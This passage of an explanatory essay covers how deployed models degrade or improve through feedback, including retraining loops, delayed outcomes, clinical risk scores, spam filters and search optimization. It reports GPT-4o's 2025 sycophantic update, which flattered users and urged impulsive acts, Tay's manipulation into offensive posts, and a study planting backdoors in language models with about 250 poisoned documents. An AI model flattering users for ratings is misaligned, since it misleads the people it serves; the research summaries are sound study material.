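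But at that prediction people watch the video for 2.5 minutes, twice as long as predicted. A video with a stable part of 2 minutes ends up with a prediction of 2.5 and an actual watch time of 5. The model ranks the two videos correctly but underestimates both by half. That could be fine for a video service, but a bank that needs to know a borrower's actual risk of default would have to correct for the penalty first. If the feedback is constant, the successive models contain enough information to make this correction. Here the changes between models are 0.5 and then 0.3. Multiplying their ratio, 0.6, by 1 + δ gives β = 1.2.

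The ranking can also go wrong if some items benefit more than others from a high prediction. Suppose the 1-minute video has a β of 1.5 and the 2-minute video has a β of 0.5. Hardt's formula gives settled predictions of 2 and 1.33, so the worse video ranks first. His conclusion that retraining will eventually settle on quality, even if clicks are "90% the model's display ranking", therefore holds only if the feedback is similar across items. Even with similar feedback, each round at that 90% level removes only 10% of the remaining error, so halving it takes about seven rounds.

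The complexity result and Hardt's theorem are compatible. Hardt assumes a much simpler kind of feedback, and his penalty changes which model retraining settles on. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, such extra penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

### Language models trained on their own output

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, whose training data increasingly contain text that earlier models wrote. Suppose each new model learns from a mixture in which a share λ comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh, high-quality text. If each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly, then after t generations

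remaining error = λᵗ × initial error

When 90% of the text is generated, the error halves about every seven generations. So a fairly small share of fresh text is enough to keep reducing the error toward zero, as long as that share doesn't shrink too fast. If the fresh share started at one half and halved each generation, about 29% of the initial error would never go away.

Developers who keep all their old data make much slower progress, because the early models' text stays in the pool. If 10% of each addition is fresh, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of generations. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many generations.

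These results leave out an important source of error, the finite sample each real model learns from. A real model can lose rare words or facts each time it is retrained, but in Hardt's calculation a model trained entirely on its predecessor's text would stay exactly as good. The calculation also assumes that the fresh text comes from an unchanging source, so it doesn't show whether a model can keep up with new events.

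### Outcomes that arrive late

Every method described here learns from outcomes, but disputed payments and loan defaults can take months to become known. Leest and colleagues add that a subscription service may count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity.

Delay does much more damage if someone is trying to cause errors. Joulani, György and Szepesvári found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the cases, but only adds to it when the cases come at random from an unchanging source.

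If Hedge again has 100 rules and 10,000 cases, but each case's outcome arrives just before the hundredth case after it, one solution is to run 100 copies in turn, so that each copy has its last outcome before it decides again. But each copy then learns from only 100 cases, which raises the limit on average regret from 1.5 to 15 percentage points. *Decentralized Online Big Data Classification* (2013) proves a smaller effect for an algorithm that learns which classifiers to trust when cases are random. Outcomes up to L cases late add at most L to its total regret, so a delay of 100 cases would add at most 1 percentage point to the average over 10,000.

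In fraud detection, criminals adapt to the algorithm, and card companies find out late which transactions were fraudulent. By the time a company learns that a new trick works, criminals may have used it thousands of times.

Late outcomes also slow down retraining. If the data for each round arrive one round late, the predictions in the example with s = 0.5 run 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and so on, so they take twice as long to approach 2. If the world is also changing, the model is always trained on outdated data. If the default rate rises by one percentage point a year, a lender that needs two years to observe defaults will predict a rate about two points too low.

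Using more recent cases can introduce a different error. Suppose 10% of borrowers default within two years, but only 3% in the first six months. A lender that trained on six-month-old loans and counted every borrower who hadn't yet defaulted as a good one would estimate the risk at 3%. If it kept only the loans with a final outcome, it would see mostly early defaults and greatly overestimate the risk.

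A company can try to estimate a model's current accuracy before outcomes are known. One method, importance weighting, measures accuracy on old cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to those that resemble current ones. Leest and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which users will leave a music service. When the service had more inactive users than before, the method's estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 1 point on average, compared with 12 points for assuming nothing had changed. When a simulated database fault made active users look inactive, the estimate was off by 16 points, compared with 9 for assuming no change.

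Importance weighting works only if the same inputs still predict the same outcomes. The database fault broke this condition, and gaming does too. If applicants faked their scores, a lender using importance weighting would estimate that its model was as accurate as before until the first of them defaulted.

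## When does learning from users make a model worse?

Feedback can make a model worse even when it is prompt and plentiful. Users may reward the wrong quality, and people who act on a prediction may prevent the predicted outcome. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Some of the data may come from saboteurs or earlier models.

### Ratings that reward flattery

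On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

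An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share v of the total reward, the flattering answer earns more when

0.6(1 − v) + 0.9v > 0.8(1 − v) + 0.6v

which is true once v exceeds 40%. Two changes that each add 15 points to v leave the candid answer ahead, but a third makes flattery the better strategy.

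Collecting more ratings wouldn't have solved the problem. Chance typically shifts an answer's average approval by about 5 percentage points with 100 ratings, and by only 0.05 with a million. But the 30-point preference for flattery in this example stays the same, so with more ratings the model learns this bias more precisely.

OpenAI's tests had the same weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. The company's other tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response.

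OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely cause but not the only one. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if people still enjoy flattery over the long term. In its second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

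For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with a later GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version. OpenAI did the grading itself and had trained the model on such scores, so the results may overstate the improvement, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

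How sycophantic a model appears can depend heavily on the measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the benchmark that mostly counts agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on the one that measures flattery and validation in social situations.

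### Do people prefer less accurate assistants?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They then asked the models questions and repeatedly challenged their answers. The version told to be accurate was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

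About 400 people used these assistants, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on their own emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the uninstructed version and the sycophantic ones did not differ significantly. A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore push the model away from the most accurate version, and might not notice a fall in accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7%.

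However, the policy questions had no correct answer, and the accuracy figures came from a separate test that the participants never saw, so they weren't penalising correct answers directly. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner, which a developer could change without making the model less accurate.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found a weaker bias than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In three collections of human judgments about chatbots' answers, the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on ratings therefore doesn't encourage flattery on every kind of question, and a developer could limit the damage by relying less on ratings for the kinds where it does.

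### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a doctor acts on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the hospital's records will look as though the warning was false.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, all of whom would develop kidney failure without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents kidney failure in 60. Every warning was correct, but the records show only 40 cases of kidney failure, so the model appears to have been wrong 60% of the time. A new model trained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 40%.

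If the hospital treats only patients with a risk above 50%, it won't treat the next 100, and all of them will develop kidney failure. Retraining on those patients' records returns the estimate to 100%. The hospital then alternates between treating everyone and treating no one, and 60 patients suffer avoidable harm every second round. Keeping the old records only delays this. If the hospital starts with 100 untreated patients and adds 100 treated ones each round, the average risk in its records drops below 50% after six rounds of treatment.

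The error depends on how often doctors follow the model. If they treat half of the patients it flags, the records contain 70 cases, and the new model still recommends treatment. It stops recommending treatment only when doctors treat more than about 83% of flagged patients, so a model's data become more distorted when doctors trust it than when they often ignore it.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023 with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions. The records came from hospitals in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The results below come from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

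| What the simulated hospital did | Effect on the models |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then built a new model to predict death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. According to HealthDay (2023), the researchers compared the models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, meaning that each flagged 90% of the patients who had the outcome. The loss of specificity therefore appears as extra false alarms. If a model's specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, false alarms would double from 20 to 40 per 100 patients without the outcome.

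The second row shows that a model can spoil another model's data. Treatment that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so patients with the warning signs of both survive more often. A team building a model to predict death might not know that the kidney model had affected its data.

These figures are simulations of what could happen, not effects observed in a real hospital. As the kidney example shows, the simulated damage depends heavily on assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how often the treatment works.

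### Keeping some data free of the model's influence

Accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether such a model is useful. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment can appear the least accurate. A hospital might then abandon a model that looks inaccurate because it is saving lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that if a model's predicted risks match what happens both before and after deployment, it is useless for decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes. In the kidney example, the benefit is the gap between the predicted risk of 100% and the observed rate of 40%.

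The hospital could instead record which patients received treatment and train the model to predict what would happen to each patient with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues call this *prediction under intervention*. Ideally, the data come from a randomized trial, because doctors may choose to treat the sickest patients, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is. If doctors treat every patient the model flags, there are no untreated flagged patients to compare them with.

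*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from patients whose doctors did not use it. A hospital can get this data by withholding the model's score for a random group of patients, called a *hold-out set*, who still get ordinary care. If the hospital withheld the score for 10 of the 100 kidney patients, and their doctors didn't spot the danger themselves, about six would suffer harm that treatment could have prevented. Any estimate based on only 10 patients would also be imprecise.

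Scotland's health service calculates a risk score called SPARRA for almost the whole population every month. It estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors use it to decide who needs extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained a new version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the old score (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If the old score had led doctors to help people with some risk factor, and that help prevented admissions, the new score might treat that factor as harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for replacing a score without allowing for this effect.

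Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In the kidney example, doctors would see the original 100% instead of the misleading 40%. In their tests, this slightly reduced accuracy. The rule also keeps scores high for people whose risk has really fallen, perhaps because of a new drug. If the health service added each later version in the same way, scores could never go down.

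Another option is to retrain less often. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when they used it to predict admissions at five dates between 2015 and 2017. When a model loses accuracy this slowly, frequent retraining brings little benefit and risks learning from spoiled data.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Some predictions make themselves come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model gives people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so these patients don't get it, and they die. Retraining the model on these deaths lowers its estimate to 0%. If ECMO has improved and could now save many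 of these patients, the hospital won't have the data to find out, because none of them receive it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still rank patients well after deployment, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the harm.

Lenders face a milder version of this problem with the applicants they reject. Learning corrects a lender's estimate of a group's default rate if the estimate is too low, but not if it is high enough that the lender rejects the whole group. If a lender believes the rate is 5% and it is really 20%, it will lend to the group and discover the mistake. But if it believes the rate is 30% and it is really 10%, it will reject them all and never find out.

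The lender can correct these errors by accepting some applicants it would normally reject. Suppose a $1,000 loan earns $150 if the borrower repays and loses the full $1,000 otherwise. If the true default rate is 30%, 100 trial loans will lose about $19,500. If it is 10%, they will earn about $3,500, and the lender will learn that it should serve the group. Lending to 10,000 such applicants a year would then earn about $350,000. A large lender can afford these trials much more easily than a small one, because the trial costs the same but the result applies to more applicants. Doctors can't experiment so freely with ECMO, since a machine used for one patient is unavailable to another.

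Users can also create gaps in the data by choosing between services. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) studies services that learn only from the people who use them. As an illustration, suppose people's tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each of two services offers a single number to everyone. People choose the service whose number is closer to their taste, and each service adjusts its number to suit its own users. The two services can settle at 0.25 and 0.75.

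This benefits users who choose well, whose average squared error is 0.021, compared with 0.083 if a single service offered everyone 0.5. But for someone with a taste of 1, the service at 0.25 has a squared error of 0.56, more than twice the error of 0.25 they would get from the single service. If the service at 0.25 expanded to reach the other's users, its accuracy on its existing customers would greatly overstate its accuracy on the new ones.

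Su and Dean's model allows some people to choose a service at random, which exposes each service to a wider mix of users. If 20% of people did so in this example, the services would settle at 0.30 and 0.70. Su and Dean prove that when services adjust their models slightly after each user, the models converge to a point where no small change would reduce users' overall error. A very different set of models might still do better. Their work is mostly theoretical and doesn't measure how much this affects real services.

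### Tay and poisoned data

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. The company took it down within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. Peter Lee, then head of research at Microsoft, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had found a weakness. He also said that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China. Having many users therefore doesn't inevitably ruin a public chatbot.

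Tay is a weaker example of harmful learning than its reputation suggests. Users prompted some of its worst posts by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published a breakdown of the rest. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and religion, which limited what hostile users could do but made it less useful.

Deliberately adding harmful examples to a model's training data is called *data poisoning*. The number of examples needed may not grow with the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. The poisoned documents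 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The models in this experiment were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the fault only made them produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't show whether the same number of documents would cause more complicated harm, or whether a fault would survive the further training that companies do before a release. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. The researchers poisoned the initial training text, so the number may not apply to ratings or conversations.

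If the result does hold more widely, poisoning gets easier as a dataset grows. Suppose one document in a million is hostile. A dataset of 10 million documents would then contain about 10 hostile ones, and a dataset of a billion would contain about 1,000. If an attack requires 250 documents rather than a fixed share of the data, only the larger dataset is vulnerable. This example assumes that the hostile documents all promote the same fault, which is unlikely without coordination. A developer can reduce the danger by limiting how much data it accepts from any one source.

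### Does training on machine-made text ruin a model?

Training on machine-generated text can damage a model even if nobody intends harm. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models first lost rare content and eventually produced text that bore little resemblance to the original, a process called *model collapse*.

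Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a word appears on average once in every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. The next model then has no example of it, and neither does any later model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this happens because each generation throws away the original data. To see why that matters, suppose each model estimates an average and then generates a new dataset of the same size around its estimate. Each dataset adds a random error with variance V.

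- If each model trains only on the latest dataset, all the errors add up. After n generations the variance is n × V.
- If each model trains on every dataset so far, including the original, the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the total. It shifts the estimate by 1/n of its own error and so adds only V/n² to the variance. The sum V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds about 1.64 × V.

After 100 generations, the variance is therefore 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models. Shumailov and colleagues had found that keeping a tenth of the original data left only minor damage.

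Part of the remaining dispute is over what counts as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard and show that even a small fixed share of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A model whose error stays limited but never shrinks meets the first standard but fails this one. This fits Hardt's calculation that developers who keep all their old data make much slower progress.

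Keeping old data and mixing it into each update also reduces an unrelated problem. Guan and colleagues describe how updating a medical model on new patients can erase what it had learned about earlier ones, especially those with rare conditions.

### Which of these problems grow with use?

The bias in users' ratings doesn't depend on how many people give them. But it could do more damage in a popular product if the developer gives ratings more weight in training because so many are available.

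When doctors prevent the outcomes a model predicts, they distort the records it learns from. This distortion grows as doctors rely more on the model, but not simply as more of them use it. If the model spreads to 50 more hospitals whose doctors follow it as often as before, each hospital's records will be as distorted as the first one's were. But fewer hospitals will be left without the model, and their patients are the natural comparison for the rest. Scotland has hardly any patients left for such a comparison, because SPARRA covers nearly everyone.

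Unobserved outcomes also become a bigger problem when many institutions use the same model. Suppose ten lenders use independent models, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is less than 1 in 100,000, so at least one lender will almost certainly lend to her and learn that she repays. If they all use the same model, the chance that all ten reject her is 30%. Having more applicants at a single lender doesn't cause this problem, and it makes trial loans more worthwhile.

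Poisoning is the clearest case of a danger that grows with the number of contributors, provided that the number of harmful documents an attack needs stays roughly constant. Attackers also have more reason to target a popular model.

As more people use language models, a larger share of new writing is machine-made. Developers can preserve what their models have already learned by keeping the original text in the training data. But that text contains nothing about later events, so they also need new human writing, which gets harder to find as their products become more popular.

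## What decides whether decay or learning wins over many years?

Growth in users gives a model more data to learn from, but it can also speed up the changes the model has to follow, for example because more people try to game it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows which effect wins.

### A balance between drift and data

Suppose a website estimates the going price of a used phone by averaging the sale prices its users reported over the last W days. It gets m reports a day, and each differs from the going price by a random error with variance v. The going price falls by d dollars a day.

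Averaging mW reports leaves a random error with variance v/(mW), so a longer window makes this error smaller. But the reports in the window are W/2 days old on average, so the estimate is too high by dW/2, and a longer window makes this error larger. The average squared error is

v/(mW) + (dW/2)²

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the best window and the least error:

W³ = 2v/(md²)

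least squared error ≈ 1.19 × (dv/m)^(2/3)

The table uses v = 1, so a typical report is about $1 off. The last column is explained below.

| Situation | Reports a day | Drift a day | Best window | Least squared error | Minimum error if reports arrive 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | $0.01 | 2.7 days | 0.00055 | 0.09 |
| 10 times the users | 10,000 | $0.01 | 1.3 days | 0.00012 | 0.09 |
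| 10 times the users and the drift | 10,000 | $0.10 | 6.5 hours | 0.00055 | 9 |
| 10 times the users, 100 times the drift | 10,000 | $1.00 | 1.4 hours | 0.0026 | 900 |

The first and third rows have the same least error because it depends only on the ratio of drift to reports. Learning therefore wins if use grows faster than drift, and decay wins if it grows more slowly. Only reports about this phone reduce the error, so a site that grows by listing other phones gets no better at pricing this one.

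The break-even point is lower if the price wanders at random. If it typically moves by s dollars a day in either direction, the lowest possible squared error is 2s√(v/(3m)). Multiplying both the number of users and the daily movement by ten would roughly triple this error. To keep this error from rising, the daily movement could grow no faster than the square root of the number of users.

### Why late outcomes change the answer

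If every report arrives L days late, the site's newest information is L days old. Its estimate is too high by at least dL, and its squared error is at least (dL)², however many users it has. With a delay of 30 days and a drift of one cent a day, the estimate is at least 30 cents too high and the squared error is at least 0.09, more than 160 times what it would be without a delay.

Ten times as many users would reduce the total error only from 0.0935 to 0.0911. If the drift also rose by 10%, the error would increase to 0.110. When outcomes arrive late, even slow growth in drift can therefore outweigh a large increase in data.

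If the site's operators noticed the steady fall, they could subtract 30 cents and remove most of this error. That wouldn't work if the price moved randomly. A price that typically moves one cent a day in either direction moves about 5.5 cents in 30 days, so no method could get the average squared error below 0.003.

Driverless cars are a favourable case for learning because most streets change slowly, few people gain by fooling the cars, and a company finds out about a crash almost immediately. This fits Waymo's crash rates, which showed no lasting rise as its mileage grew.

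### Theorems about a moving target

The phone example involves estimating only one number, but mathematicians have found a similar balance for models that sort cases into two classes. David Helmbold and Philip Long published the main early results in 1994, and Long improved them in 1999. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises and extends this work. These theorems limit a learner's error against a correct rule that keeps changing, whereas the guarantee for Hedge compares the learner with the best fixed rule.

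In this setting, the correct rule can change after every case, but each change alters the right answer for at most a share Δ of cases. The VC dimension, k, measures how flexible the possible rules are. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. For a single cut-off on a credit score, k is 1.

A model trained on the last M cases has an error of about k/M because its data are limited, and another of about MΔ/2 because the older cases followed outdated rules. The total is smallest when M makes these two errors equal, and is then roughly √(kΔ), ignoring constants and logarithms.

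Long proved that some algorithm can keep its error below ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/k. Helmbold and Long had already shown that, for several common types of rule, no algorithm can do this once Δ exceeds a larger constant times ε²/k.

These results measure drift per case, Δ. If the right answer changes for a share D of cases each day and N cases arrive each day, Δ is D/N, so the result again depends on the ratio of drift to use. With k = 10, D = 1% and N = 1,000, the rough formula gives an error of 1%. Ten times as many cases would reduce the error to about 0.3%, but if drift also rose tenfold, it would return to 1%.

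This calculation assumes that the recorded answers are all correct. If some are wrong, the error from limited data falls only as √(k/M), and the same balance gives an extra error of about (kΔ)^(1/3). The typical error in the phone example also follows the cube root of drift divided by use. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) derives bounds for the noisy case and notes that they can't be improved in general.

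A company can choose a good window without knowing the drift in advance. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the longest recent stretch of cases on which some rule still makes few errors. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that another method achieves an error within a constant factor of the best window's.

The theorems in Hanneke and colleagues' paper assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction and that the changes don't depend on the model. Spammers break the second assumption by changing their messages to get past the filter.

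### The game between spammers and filters

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied spam as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They used a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against spam and combines the evidence. Their test data were 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list.

In the simulation, a spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each word added, so it was worth adding up to 20 innocent-looking words. In other versions, the spammer lost points by the character instead, or replaced words with synonyms. The researchers also built a second filter that allows for these tricks. For each message, it works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and includes their probabilities in its estimate.

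| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to messages, the ordinary filter became useless, while the second filter did as well as if nobody had disguised anything. But conditions were close to ideal for the second filter, because it had exact figures for how much each trick reduced the spammer's gain, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed.

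When spammers and the filter both kept adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. Spammers switched to other words, and when the first set began to look innocent to the filter again, spammers went back to it.

Spammers change their tricks suddenly, so steady drift is a poor model of their behaviour. Suppose a filter needs 1,000 reports to recognise a new trick, each report arrives a day late, and spammers invent a new trick every 20 days. A small email provider that gets 100 reports a day is vulnerable for 11 of every 20 days, or 55% of the time. A large one that gets 100,000 a day is vulnerable for just over one day in 20, or about 5% of the time. But if its size leads spammers to invent a new trick every two days, the large provider is vulnerable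 about half the time. More reports would barely help, because nearly all of that vulnerability comes from the one-day delay.

### How well do spam filters work now?

Published test scores are a poor guide to whether a spam filter will stay accurate over many years. *Classification of Spam Emails through Hierarchical Clustering and Supervised Learning* (2020) cites a filter that correctly classified 99.89% of the emails in one public collection and 98.76% in another. Both collections contain messages from the early 2000s, so the scores show how well the filter recognised older kinds of spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering* argues for testing filters on a realistic stream of mail, in which the amount and content of spam change and blocking a legitimate message does more harm than letting spam through.

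Gmail has well over a billion users. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. In 2023 it said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which came to nearly 15 billion messages a day.

These figures measure different things, but they are consistent with steady accuracy. If half of all incoming mail is spam, blocking 99.9% of it leaves an inbox that is about 0.1% spam. But "more than 99.9%" could mean 99.91% or 99.99%, and the first lets through nine times as much spam as the second. Google also measured its own product, and may not have counted spam that neither its filter nor its users recognised.

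The figures are still evidence against a large loss of accuracy, since a filter that had lost even one percentage point could not meet the 2023 claim. But they describe a filter that Google kept updating, so they don't show how long it would have stayed accurate without updates.

Google has also made spam harder to send. Since February 2024, it has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to prove where the messages come from and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. These rules make the filter harder to game without making it better at telling spam from legitimate mail, and they give honest senders extra work.

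### Search engines and product reviews

Website owners use *search engine optimization* (SEO) to try to raise their position in search results. Some of this work, such as writing a clear title, helps readers, and some is an attempt to game the ranking. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites an estimate that the SEO industry is worth $80 billion.

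In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. The study ran from August 2022 to September 2023. They counted *affiliate links*, which pay a website when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something, and used them as one sign that a page might exist mainly to make money.

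About 29% of the pages in Google's results had such links, compared with 42% for Bing and 18% for a simple research search engine that ranks pages by matching words. The lower share for the research engine suggests that optimized pages do especially well on the search engines they target. This isn't proof, because the research engine also searched a smaller collection and was worse at finding reviews.

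Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study, about one every five weeks. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, but pages with affiliate links gradually regained some of their lost places in the results before the next one. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70%. The researchers couldn't tell whether Bing acted against spam or benefited from Google's updates, which may have caused some of the pages to disappear.

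The results therefore don't show that Google was getting worse at excluding affiliate spam. But the pages' wording became more repetitive on all the search engines, which the researchers take as a sign of lower quality. This is an indirect measure, and nobody judged whether the pages answered the searches well. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reports that Google objected to the study's narrow focus on product reviews.

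*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 35.7% of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still returned for that query in March 2024. Yet three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites Google returned. So search results can change a great deal without much change in their quality.

*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted advertisements for illegal goods and services that sellers had planted in search results through other people's websites. Between November 2022 and November 2023, the number found on Google fell by 26%, from 6.9 million to 5.1 million. But the number of different contact details in them rose by 58%, which may mean that more sellers were using the trick. On Bing the number of advertisements fell from 458,710 to 672, which shows that one search engine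 can nearly eliminate a trick that is still common on another.

These studies can't be combined into one long series, because they used different measures and each covered about a year at most. Their findings are consistent with search engines and spammers taking turns gaining the advantage, but they don't show whether search results are better or worse than they were twenty years ago.

### Pages written for AI answers

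Chatbots that search the web now choose which sources to use, and a new industry called *generative engine optimization* advises website owners on how to get chatbots to cite their sites. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested some of this advice on 158,099 answers to commercial questions, most of which were about home internet services. They collected the answers over 90 days from models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

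Pages with a section of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations from chatbots than pages without one. But among pages on the same website, those with such a section had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Websites that chatbots already cited often were more likely to use these sections, which made the sections look effective. The same was true of summary boxes, author details, faster pages and *schema markup*, code that labels a page's contents for search engines.

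A page whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation more closely did have 15.5% more citations than other pages on its site. This could be real improvement, if companies wrote paragraphs that answer common questions, or gaming, if they only copied the wording of the questions.

Whether a chatbot cites a page depends much more on whether the chatbot's own search finds it than on the page's features. For ChatGPT, being found explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, compared with 2.8% for all the page features together. The search is also unpredictable. ChatGPT rewrites each question into several new queries, and when the researchers asked the same question twice in one day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

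Citations also changed over time. For ChatGPT, two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation in citations between pages on the same site. A website owner who copies what worked in July may therefore find it no longer works in September. This instability makes gaming harder but not impossible. Chen and Koudas were able to repeat their questions and see which pages ChatGPT's search had found, and a company that sells optimization could do the same.

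The study counted citations but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether optimized pages make answers less accurate. The small models it used through APIs may also behave differently from the chatbots most people use. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) is more useful for this question because it measures both how visible a rewritten page becomes and how useful the resulting answer is.

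Being cited is also different from shaping the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that the pages with the most influence on answers tended to be longer and to contain definitions, numbers and comparisons. But Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT was *less* likely to cite longer pages and comparisons among pages equally high in its search results. A website owner may therefore have to choose between more citations and more influence on the answer.

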